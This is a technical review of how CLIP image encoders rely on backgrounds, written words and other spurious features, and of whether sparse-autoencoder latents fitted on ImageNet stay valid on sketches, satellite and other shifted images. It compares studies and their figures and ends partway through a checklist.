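If most captioned photographs of polar bears show snow, an encoder can lower its training loss by treating snow as evidence for "polar bear". Researchers call such a feature spurious because it appears with the class in the training data but doesn't define it. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set that measures how much CLIP models rely on backgrounds.

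One dataset contains 7,174 "easy" and 5,926 "hard" photographs of 45 animal species, taken from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings. The backgrounds were labelled by hand, and a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified the photographs. For each species, the easy group contains photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it was least accurate. Species were included only if accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds.

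The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in front of trees. Accuracy over the whole set fell by 30 points, from 67.1% to 37.0%. It fell by 22 to 24 points for three other ViT-B/32 CLIP models, whose results were not used to choose the groups. Choosing the groups by the first model's results therefore exaggerates that model's drop, but most of the drop also appears in other CLIP models.

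The CounterAnimal project page, which has the paper's earlier title, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, says that CLIP models are less robust to backgrounds than ImageNet classifiers. The later paper limits this claim to the spurious features that CounterAnimal captures. The limit matters because a CLIP model's errors determined which CounterAnimal photographs count as hard. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, since its photographs are ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

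The difference also shrinks when the models compared are equally accurate on the easy group:

| Model | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's CLIP | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP on LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet classifier | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's CLIP | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet classifier | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP on DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% |
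| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet classifier | 89.1% | 81.5% |

In these comparisons, the ImageNet classifiers score from half a point below CLIP to about 5 points above it on the hard group, and the test was chosen to be difficult for CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) used a different set of misleading images, including 50 previously known artefacts, and found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. The ranking seems to depend on which model's mistakes were used to choose the test images.

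Larger CLIP models did better on CounterAnimal. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the accuracy drop shrank from 24.2 points for ViT-B/32 to 10.6 for the largest model. More data alone hardly helped. The ViT-B/16 model lost 20.9 points when trained on LAION-400M and 20.0 when trained on LAION-2B, but 14.4 when trained on DFN-2B, a strictly filtered dataset.

Wang and colleagues also prove that contrastive training can make an encoder rely on the background. Xue and colleagues had used nearly the same mathematical model to argue that captions help an encoder learn about the cow and not just the grass. The two results differ because Wang and colleagues assume a stronger background. If the animal's feature has an average strength of 1 and a variance of $\sigma^2$, the encoder misclassifies at least about half of the images with a misleading background once the background's strength $\mu$ satisfies

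$$\mu \ge \frac{\sigma^2 + 2}{2}$$

and the background almost always matches the class in training. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the background has to be 1.5 times as strong as the animal. In these models, then, detailed captions can outweigh a moderate background but not one that dominates the picture.

### Is the background really to blame?

The easy and hard photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. The easy flamingos are in water and the hard ones are against the sky, so many of the hard ones are probably flying. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone cannot explain the gap.

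Results in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) support this. A base-size CLIP model scored 83.5% on photographs with common backgrounds and 68.0% on those with rare ones, a gap of 15.5 points. Given only the foreground of each photograph, it scored 81.6% and 68.4%, so 13.2 points of the gap remained. Most of the gap seems to come from how the animals look in the rare-background photographs.

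*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by measuring which part of an image supports a prediction. The method groups image patches with similar embeddings into clusters, such as the bird, the water and the bank. It then blocks attention to one cluster at a time, in every layer, and records how far the image's similarity to the predicted class name falls. An error counts as background-driven if the clusters that cause the largest drops overlap mainly with the background.

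OpenAI's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. That is about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group, so background-driven errors account for roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Most often, the model confused similar animals, for example by labelling a jaguar as a cheetah.

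This method probably undercounts the influence of backgrounds, because a prediction depends on the difference between two class scores. Suppose a polar bear on grass has these contributions to its similarity scores:

| Region | "polar bear" | "brown bear" |
|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Grass | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The model predicts "brown bear", and most of the image's similarity to that label comes from the animal, so the method would record a confusion between similar species. But the prediction would have been correct without the grass. Measuring each region's effect on the difference between the scores for "brown bear" and the correct label would catch such cases. The foreground-only test above doesn't have this problem, and most of the gap remained in that test.

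### Changing one thing at a time

Agarwal and colleagues made a test set called COVAR to separate backgrounds from other causes. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. They then varied the scale, viewpoint, position, rotation or cropping of these 33,000 pictures, for a total of 396,000.

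OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate in the new settings than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for a few classes to more than 50 points for others. Part of the drop may come from the editing model, which can distort the object or leave visible flaws. Editing the same objects into their usual settings would show how much.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 variants of CLIP, including several SigLIP models. Four of them show the main pattern:

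| Encoder | New setting | Also a new viewpoint | Also a changed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% (15.6%) | 26.1% (16.8%) | 25.0% (33.9%) |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% (23.6%) | 28.5% (22.9%) | 24.2% (50.7%) |
| SigLIP 2, SO size | 63.3% (25.3%) | 34.1% (27.0%) | 36.9% (42.3%) |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, 378 pixels | 65.2% (15.9%) | 36.7% (16.8%) | 39.3% (30.4%) |

*Accuracy, with the share of errors that were background-driven in brackets.*

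A new viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as a change of scale, but barely changed the share of background-driven errors. The encoder apparently failed to recognise the object from that angle. When the object became smaller, background-driven errors rose sharply, plausibly because fewer patches show the object and more show its surroundings. Some of this rise could also come from the measurement, since a larger background is more likely to overlap with the important regions.

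Even for ViT-H/14, the most accurate model overall, the background caused 30.4% of errors on rescaled objects. Smaller patches seem to reduce this share. Among models trained on DataComp-1B, it was 50.7% for ViT-B/32 and 30.5% for ViT-B/16.

### Removing the heads that describe places

None of these tests shows where the background enters the embedding. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, traced it to individual attention heads. Since every head and MLP adds its output to the class token, the embedding is a sum:

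$$f_v(x) = \sum_{l,h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} + \text{MLP terms} + \text{starting value}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives it when updating the class token. $W^{l,h}$ is the head's learned matrix, and $P$ is the final projection into the space shared with text. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which the researchers handle by treating each image's scaling factor as a constant. Summing $c_{i,l,h}$ over all tokens gives the total contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$.

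Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet photographs. Replacing every MLP term in a ViT-L/14 lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. The early attention layers also had little direct effect, so almost all of the direct effect came from the 64 attention heads in the last four layers. Earlier layers still matter indirectly, because later heads use their output.

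Because each head's contribution lies in the same space as text, the researchers could describe it in words. They wrote 3,498 general image descriptions with ChatGPT's help. For each head, their algorithm picks the description whose text vector accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that vector's direction from the outputs and the remaining text vectors, and repeats. The top descriptions for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads specialised in colours, textures, counting or places, though many had no clear role.

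Gandelsman and colleagues then tested the place heads on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Zero-shot CLIP models often label a land bird on water as a water bird. The researchers used the text descriptions to pick out the heads for geographic location and image setting, and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

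| Heads removed | ViT-H/14 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 47.7% | 45.6% |
| Place heads | 43.3% | 72.9% | 57.5% |
| Ten random heads (best trial) | 37.0% | 57.7% | 52.3% |

*Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.*

In the ViT-L/14, accuracy rose by 25.2 points on land birds over water and from 66.2% to 77.8% on water birds over land. Accuracy on the two groups with matching backgrounds changed by at most one point. The evidence for the heads' roles is weaker in the other encoders, because the best random trial produced more than half of the gain in the ViT-B/16, and the gain was small in the ViT-H/14.

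The ViT-L/14 result shows that in many of these errors, the embedding contains the correct evidence but the place heads outweigh it. Suppose the other heads add 0.02 more to the score for "land bird" than to the score for "water bird", and the place heads add 0.03 more to "water bird". "Water bird" then scores higher overall, but replacing the place heads' output with an average puts "land bird" ahead. This differs from the doodle failure in Kempf and colleagues' small CLIP models, which seemed to process doodles through largely separate neurons.

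Removing a whole head may remove more than information about places. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) instead splits the weights of the last four layers of a ViT-L/14 into 4,096 directions. A language model uses a text description of each direction to rate how strongly it relates to backgrounds or locations, from 1 to 5. The method then deletes every direction rated 3 or higher.

### When does masking the background help?

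A simpler idea is to cover the background before the image enters the encoder. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, September 2026) tested this on eight datasets with a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. The method finds the object by clustering the patches, blacks out everything else, and keeps only half of the patch tokens to save computing power.

| Dataset | Misleading feature | Original images | Masked images |
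|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 50.8% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | background | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| MetaShifts | one of 11 kinds of scene | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| CelebA | the person's gender | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | randomly swapped background | 87.5% | 26.3% |

*Accuracy on the worst group in each dataset.*

On Waterbirds, masking without discarding tokens gave almost the same gain, so the benefit came from hiding the background. Masking helped on only one other dataset, UrbanCars. Ordinary accuracy, averaged over all eight datasets, fell from 79.9% to 48.2%. On CelebA, the misleading feature is part of the person, so hiding the background cannot remove it.

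Some of the harm comes from the black pixels, which are an unusual input. When Zawish and Davy made the background grey-scale instead of black, worst-group accuracy on CelebA went from 17% below the unmasked result to 6% above it, in relative terms. On ImageNet-9, it was still 50% below the unmasked result.

They also propose a way to predict whether masking will help. On Waterbirds, patches showing the background were more similar to the text "a photo of a bird" than patches showing the bird. Their measure, SIM, is the average difference over the dataset's $G$ groups:

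$$\text{SIM} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\bar{s}_{\text{background}}(g) - \bar{s}_{\text{object}}(g)\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean similarity between patches and the prompt. A positive value is supposed to mean that masking will help. The sign was right for seven of the eight datasets, with MetaShifts as the exception. One of the seven was a tie at 0% accuracy, and without it the result is no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.063$).

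A more serious problem is how the method decides which patches show the object. Where Zawish and Davy expected a misleading background, they treated the cluster less similar to the prompt as the object, which makes SIM positive almost automatically. For datasets such as CelebA they reversed the rule, which makes SIM negative. The sign may therefore mostly reflect their prior beliefs about each dataset. With all six encoders they tried, SIM was indeed positive for Waterbirds, UrbanCars and MetaShifts, and negative for CelebA. A fair test would use one rule for every dataset, or object outlines drawn by people.

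The accuracy results don't depend on SIM's sign. They show that masking helps when a background reliably points to the wrong class, but can greatly reduce accuracy in other cases.

### Written words

Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a written word can change CLIP's prediction, and later models still have this weakness. In the audit *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (April 2026), Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues tested 22 models on images with misleading words and on two kinds of unusual scene. One of their test sets, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading printed or handwritten labels attached.

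"Robust CLIP" models, fine-tuned to resist tiny adversarial changes to pixels, scored only 31.6% on RTA-100, worse than standard CLIP. Resistance to one kind of attack therefore did not carry over to another. *From What to How* also found that CLIP handles images containing text significantly worse than linear classifiers do, although larger CLIP models and more detailed prompts reduced the problem.

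Jia and colleagues masked CLIP's attention heads one at a time and found that some respond disproportionately to text. Masking a single critical head changed accuracy by more than 15%. This fits an earlier finding by Gandelsman and colleagues that the top five descriptions for one late head in a ViT-L/14 were all of photographs of single letters. As with backgrounds, evidence from a few heads can outweigh evidence from the object.

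### Cluttered and unusual scenes

The audit found nothing similar for ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs. No head consistently stood out, and maps of the image regions that influenced CLIP's predictions were diffuse in cluttered scenes. Robust CLIP's accuracy was 34.2%, again lower than standard CLIP's.

The result was the same for a set of generated animal pictures with odd combinations of features, such as green dogs wearing clothes in fog. CLIP scored 38.3% on these when choosing among ten classes. That score is weak evidence about unusual scenes in general, because the pictures came from a search for descriptions that cause errors.

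Jia and colleagues suggest that these failures come from a broad mismatch between images and text rather than a few faulty heads. Alternatively, ImageNet-A may mix several causes of failure. The only thing its photographs share is that a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and one may show a tiny object while another shows an object from an odd angle. COVAR suggests that these two problems affect the encoder in different ways. Sorting the photographs by cause before masking heads could reveal patterns that are hidden when results are averaged over the whole dataset. Masking one head at a time would also miss a problem that several heads share.

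SigLIP 2 outperformed CLIP on nearly all the classification tests. Its influential regions stayed on the main object in ImageNet-A photographs, and no head had an especially large effect. The audit suggests that more varied or better targeted training data may explain this, but SigLIP 2 also has a different loss and additional training tasks. In COVAR, the SO-size SigLIP 2 model was more accurate than most, but the background caused a larger share of its errors.

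### Do failures activate rare latents?

Jia and colleagues offer another explanation, based on a sparse autoencoder. For each latent, they plotted how often it activates, its average value and its label entropy, which measures how widely its activity is spread over classes. On ImageNet, most of the prominent latents had high entropy. On RTA-100, ImageNet-A and the generated animals, many rarely active, low-entropy latents appeared. The researchers conclude that difficult images activate specialised latents that are normally dormant, and that this fragments the representation and causes errors.

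At least part of this change could be arithmetic. With $C$ classes, label entropy cannot exceed $\ln C$:

| Test set | Classes | Maximum label entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 5.30 |
| RTA-100 | 100 | 4.61 |
| Generated animals | 10 | 2.30 |

A latent that responds equally to every class would score 6.91 on ImageNet and 2.30 on the generated animals, even if the encoder processed both sets the same way.

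The number of images has a similar effect. A latent that is active on one image in every thousand is active on about 50 images in a set of 50,000, and these can belong to many classes. In a set of 1,000 it is active on about one, so its label entropy is zero. Dividing each entropy by $\ln C$ would correct for the number of classes but not for the number of images.

For ImageNet-A, the right control is a random sample of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes, with the same number of images per class. For RTA-100 and the generated animals, the controls should be ordinary photographs of the same categories. If the rare, low-entropy latents also appear in these samples, the shift didn't cause them.

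Even if the latents are active only on the difficult images, they may have nothing to do with the errors. Researchers would also have to compare correctly and incorrectly classified images of the same class within each test set, then switch these latents off and see whether the predictions improve.

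## Do concepts found on one kind of image still hold on another?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted on ImageNet photographs can describe other images inaccurately even when the encoder represents them well. The evidence so far suggests these SAEs work fairly well on other everyday photographs and less reliably on images less like ImageNet. So when a latent appears or disappears on unusual images, as in the 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues, the cause could be the SAE rather than CLIP.

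### Four ways an SAE can fail

**The average activation moves.** Suppose activations average $\mu$ on photographs and $\mu'$ on sketches. Before the SAE applies its ReLU or top-k step, latent $i$ has the value

$$w_i\cdot x + b_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu')}_{\text{varies between sketches}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(\mu'-\mu)}_{\text{same for every sketch}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu + b_i}_{\text{same for every image}}$$

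*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar split to explain that some latents are always on or always off because the fixed part outweighs the part that varies. A change of domain can have the same effect. Suppose a latent's values on photographs follow a bell curve with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is active on about 16% of them. If the middle term adds 1.0 on sketches, the latent is active on about 84% of them, and if it subtracts 1.0, on about 0.1%.

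To test whether a shift in average activation changed how often the latents fire, a researcher can subtract the sketches' average from their activations, add the photographs' average, and run the SAE again. If the latents return to their usual frequencies, the shift was the cause. This procedure also removes whatever the encoder represents about sketches in general, so it is useful for diagnosing the problem but a poor way to fix it.

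**The dictionary lacks a direction for the concept.** For example, an SAE fitted on ImageNet photographs may have no latent for charcoal. A bigger dictionary can fix this, but it may need far more latents. *domain specific saes*, a post about language models, quotes an estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

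The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) detects directions missing from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) if it is computed with the new domain's own mean. It should be compared with the FVU on photographs. For Ro and colleagues' SAEs, FVU on held-out ImageNet photographs was 0.099 for ViT-B/16 and 0.176 for ViT-L/14. On the outlier tokens of ViT-B/16 alone, it was 0.021. Those tokens have such large activations that they can keep the overall FVU low while the reconstruction of ordinary patches gets worse, so it is safer to compute FVU separately for outlier tokens and ordinary patches.

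**Latents become active too widely or not at all.** A moved average or competition between latents can cause this, as competition does in the worked example of the hen. Thresholds can also cause it, even when a latent's direction has almost nothing to do with the domain. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* found latents that were active almost only for images, or only for text, because one kind of input cleared the threshold more often. Their directions were nearly useless for telling images from text. The measures to check are how often each latent is active, how many latents are never active, and the average number active per image. The average is uninformative for a Top-k SAE, which fixes it in advance.

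A name chosen for a latent from one set of images may not fit what it responds to in another. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP latent that was active on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a latent that was also active on Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. Anyone naming it from ImageNet would have called it a lamp latent. Neither FVU nor the activity counts would have revealed the mismatch, which can only be found by looking at images from the new domain.

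### Is the dictionary at fault, or the way the SAE uses it?

An SAE learns a dictionary and also a quick rule, its own encoder, for choosing latents from it. The rule might fail on new images while the dictionary is still good. To find out, a researcher can discard the rule, keep the dictionary, and solve for the best latent values $h$ separately for each activation $z$:

$$\min_{h}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}}\,h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

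In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on new combinations of known concepts in artificial data. The training data combined concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, and the test data combined 1 with 3, much as a sketched lion combines a familiar animal with a familiar medium. The SAEs handled the new combination badly. Solving for each input's concepts separately with the same learned dictionary did not fix this, but doing so with the true dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly, which shows that the learned directions were substantially wrong.

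If CLIP SAEs behave the same way, adjusting thresholds for a new domain won't be enough. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues worked with artificial data and language models, and their result may not hold for images. The swap needs no retraining, so it would be easy to test on photographs and drawings.

### Classifiers built on ImageNet latents

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested whether latents learned on ImageNet remain useful under domain shift. They fitted SAEs on the final-layer embeddings that CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet produced for ImageNet's training photographs. For each encoder, they then trained two linear classifiers to predict ImageNet's labels, one from the original embeddings and one from the SAE's latents, and tested both on the shifted datasets.

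| Classifier input | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP embedding | 79.7% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% |
| CLIP latents | 81.9% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% |
| DINOv2 embedding | 83.2% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| DINOv2 latents | 83.8% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% |
| ResNet embedding | 80.1% | 68.6% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 27.3% |
| ResNet latents | 78.3% | 66.4% | 25.4% | 2.6% | 23.2% |

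Olson and colleagues' reported results only weakly support their conclusion that SAE features improve out-of-distribution generalisation. Across the three encoders and four shifted datasets, the features raised accuracy in five cases and lowered it in seven. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell for all three encoders, by almost nine points for DINOv2.

For CLIP, the latents helped on ImageNet-V2, made almost no difference on sketches, and hurt on the other two sets. They gave a better classifier of photographs but added no effective robustness, since the gain on V2 is about what the higher ImageNet score predicts. On the trend line that Recht and colleagues fitted, each extra point on ImageNet comes with 1.11 points on V2. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which predicts the 2.4-point gain observed on V2.

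Some of the improvement on photographs may also come from how the classifiers were trained. Olson and colleagues note that they could not tune them extensively, and that tuning might have raised the scores of the original embeddings. But an SAE trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original embeddings, so having eight times as many inputs is not enough to explain the gain.

Classification accuracy is also a weak test of whether concepts keep their meaning across image types. A classifier that weighs thousands of latents can label a drawn lion correctly even if half of them have changed meaning. When accuracy falls, the embedding may still contain the information needed for classification. Classifiers using SAEs with strict sparsity penalties were accurate when given latent values from before the activation function. Those values are a linear transformation of the embedding,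 so the activation threshold must have been discarding useful information.

A further experiment tested whether any latents match broad categories, such as whales or woodwind instruments, by measuring the share of a category's ImageNet classes on which each latent is active. Of 491,520 latents, 479 covered more than 99% of a category, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the original 61,440 coordinates. The experiment used only DINOv2 and ImageNet's classes. It is still unknown whether CLIP has such latents and whether they are also active on drawings of whales.

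### When reconstruction error misleads

FVU is the obvious warning signal for an SAE on unfamiliar images. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested it as one. Their method tries to improve CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by amplifying whichever latents are active for an image. With $b$ for the SAE's centring vector, $\varepsilon$ for its reconstruction error and $\alpha$ for the strength, the activation $x$ becomes

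$$x + \alpha\,(x - b) + \alpha\,\varepsilon$$

before rescaling to its original length. If reconstruction is perfect, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the individual latents drop out of the formula. The method then just pushes the image away from the average of the SAE's training data. Its results therefore depend on how well that average and the reconstruction suit the new images, and they reveal little about what the latents mean.

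Chatzoudis and colleagues fitted one shared SAE on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and the bird photographs of CUB-200. On ViT-B/32, its FVU was 0.22, 0.45 and 1.93 respectively. The result for the birds is much worse than always predicting the mean, and amplification lowered accuracy on them from 51.8% to 48.8%. So including a domain in the training data does not guarantee that the SAE will reconstruct it well. The birds made up only about 4% of the training images. They were also the only sharp ones, because CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet images are 32 and 64 pixels wide and look blurred once enlarged for CLIP.

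They then tried six datasets that the shared SAE had not been trained on. As a safeguard, they proposed skipping amplification when an image's FVU exceeds a threshold, set so that 90% of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images pass.

| Dataset | No SAE | The dataset's own SAE | Shared SAE, no threshold | Images passing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 0% |
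| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% | 0.1% |
| Flowers | 63.7% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 0.1% |
| Food | 80.7% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 0% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 2.3% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 31.6% | 34.7% | 30.8% | 54.2% |

The threshold prevented the large losses on aircraft and scenes. It also blocked nearly all the images of flowers, food and objects, where amplification would have helped a little. Surprisingly, over half of the satellite images passed, and amplifying only those lowered accuracy to 30.4%. With looser thresholds, up to 92% passed and accuracy was about the same as without an SAE.

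Resolution is a likely reason the shared SAE reconstructs satellite images better than photographs of food. EuroSAT's images are 64 pixels wide, like those in Tiny-ImageNet, so FVU may have reflected blur more than subject matter. The formula suggests why a low FVU still didn't help. The shared SAE pushes a satellite image away from the average everyday picture, while EuroSAT's own SAE pushes it away from the average satellite image, which brings out what distinguishes one field or river from another.

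### Reusing an SAE after the encoder has changed

People often adapt CLIP before using it on specialist images, so an old SAE may meet unfamiliar images and an altered encoder at the same time. A common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

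$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is 768 by 768, $B$ might be 768 by 8 and $A$ might be 8 by 768. Training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, and the correction $BA$ can change that matrix's output along only eight directions. *Target Semantics Clustering via Text Representations for Robust Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) adapted CLIP this way, correcting two of the attention matrices in each layer. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training gives an encoder of the original size.

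*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift*, a study from the ICML 2026 conference, asks whether an SAE survives this. It compares three configurations:

| Encoder | SAE |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Generic, fitted on the original encoder |
| LoRA-adapted CLIP | The same generic SAE |
| LoRA-adapted CLIP | Domain-matched, fitted on the adapted encoder |

According to the abstract, reusing the generic SAE became unreliable as images moved away from ImageNet-like data. Reconstruction error, accuracy after reconstruction, sparsity, the use of latents, and how selectively latents responded to particular classes all got worse. Retraining the SAE on the adapted encoder's activations recovered much of the loss.

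The design only partly separates the effect of the new domain from the effect of adapting the encoder. For example, the generic SAE might have an FVU of 0.10 on ImageNet and 0.30 on satellite images with the original encoder, and 0.40 on satellite images with the adapted one. The new domain would then add 0.20 and the adaptation another 0.10. If the domain-matched SAE brought FVU down to 0.12, we couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from each change, because that SAE was fitted on new images and on a new encoder's activations at once. A fourth configuration, the original encoder with an SAE fitted on its activations for satellite images, would help. If that also reached 0.12, new training images would be enough to fix the part of the increase caused by the domain.

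*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth, 2026) describes another way to isolate the adaptation, so far for language models. It runs the same input through a model with and without the adapter and subtracts one activation from the other, so the difference comes entirely from the adapter. With CLIP, one could then measure how much of that difference lies along directions in the old dictionary.

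### A score that penalises broad activity

The ICML study also introduces a Domain-Aware Monosemanticity Score (DAMS). Standard scores rate a latent by the images that activate it most, and under domain shift they can overrate a latent that is active on nearly every image. DAMS penalises this broad activity.

In a collection of satellite images, a latent's ten top images may all show forest even though the latent is active on 90% of the collection. The score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses more than the top images, but it can also make a latent that distinguishes nothing seem fairly focused. A latent that is equally active on every image scores the average similarity between images. That average is low for ImageNet's varied photographs, but it might be 0.6 for satellite images, which all look somewhat alike. The score also depends on the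 encoder used to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports inflated scores from encoders whose embeddings all point in similar directions.

Penalizing latents that are active on many images creates a problem for research on domains. A latent for "seen from above" should be active on every satellite image, and one for "pencil lines" on every pencil sketch. DAMS would presumably penalize both, although their names are correct and they may be what the researcher is looking for. To judge such latents, one has to include images from other domains and check that the latents stay inactive there.

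### Medical, satellite and astronomical images

Several groups working on specialist images have fitted new SAEs instead of reusing ones from ImageNet. *From What to How* used ImageNet for its general CLIP models, but fitted a separate SAE for a skin-lesion CLIP model, using three years of images from the ISIC collections. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fitted SAEs directly to embeddings from two satellite models, AlphaEarth and Tessera. With 16 active latents, the best reconstructions had a cosine similarity with the original embeddings of 0.99 for AlphaEarth and about 0.95 for Tessera. These results show that sparse descriptions of specialist images are possible, but not whether an ImageNet SAE could have provided them.

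*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested transfer more directly, using DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. It fitted SAEs on ImageNet alone and compared their latents with the labelled regions of ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes. The latents matched the labels better than directions from older methods did on almost every measure. However, ADE20K also consists of photographs, so this is a change of subject more than of style.

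Good reconstruction in a specialist domain doesn't guarantee that individual latents are useful there. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compared 15 dictionaries by changing activations along their directions and measuring the effect on the model. One of its SAEs had an FVU of only 0.032. All 15 dictionaries did better than a random direction of the same length, but their success varied widely, and FVU did not predict which would work.

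### Do different training images produce the same latents?

If an SAE fitted on sketches finds the same latents as one fitted on photographs, those latents probably reflect the encoder and not the choice of images. The usual measure pairs up the directions of two dictionaries as well as possible and averages their cosine similarities:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\left(d_i,\ d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

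Here $c$ is the number of latents and $\pi$ is the pairing.

Two SAEs trained on the same data can differ a lot if they start from different random weights. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* fitted five SAEs to the same SigLIP 2 embeddings and found an average stability of 0.16. Almost all of the instability was in rarely used latents. The 512 most used of the 4,096 latents accounted for about 99% of total activity and had a stability of 0.92. Many of the rare ones still had a clear meaning, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. A latent for an unusual drawing technique could easily be in this unstable group.

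The same work also varied the training data, from five images per caption to five captions per image, and the most used latents stayed much the same. This is encouraging, but all the images came from one collection of photographs, so the result doesn't show what happens with sketches.

For DINOv2, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a stability of about 0.5 between ordinary Top-k SAEs, and interprets this to mean that roughly half the concepts survive a new run. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every direction moved by about 60 degrees. The paper's alternative, which builds directions out of real activations, was more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that both runs began from the same cluster centres, so their final agreement may just reflect that shared starting point. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports much better consistency between runs, in both vision and language models, after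 solving for each input's latent values separately during training.

A comparison between domains therefore needs a baseline. If the stability between two photograph SAEs is 0.5, and the stability between a photograph SAE and a sketch SAE is also 0.5, changing the images made no measurable difference. Only a drop below the photograph baseline would suggest that the domain matters. But the drop could also occur because sketch SAEs are less stable, so they should be compared with each other.

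### Checks before trusting an SAE on new images

Each of these needs the same measurement on held-out photographs for comparison, with the same number of images and, where possible, the same classes.

1. Compute FVU on the new images with their own mean, separately for the class token, ordinary patches and outlier tokens. Match the resolution of the two sets, so that blur doesn't pass for a change of style.
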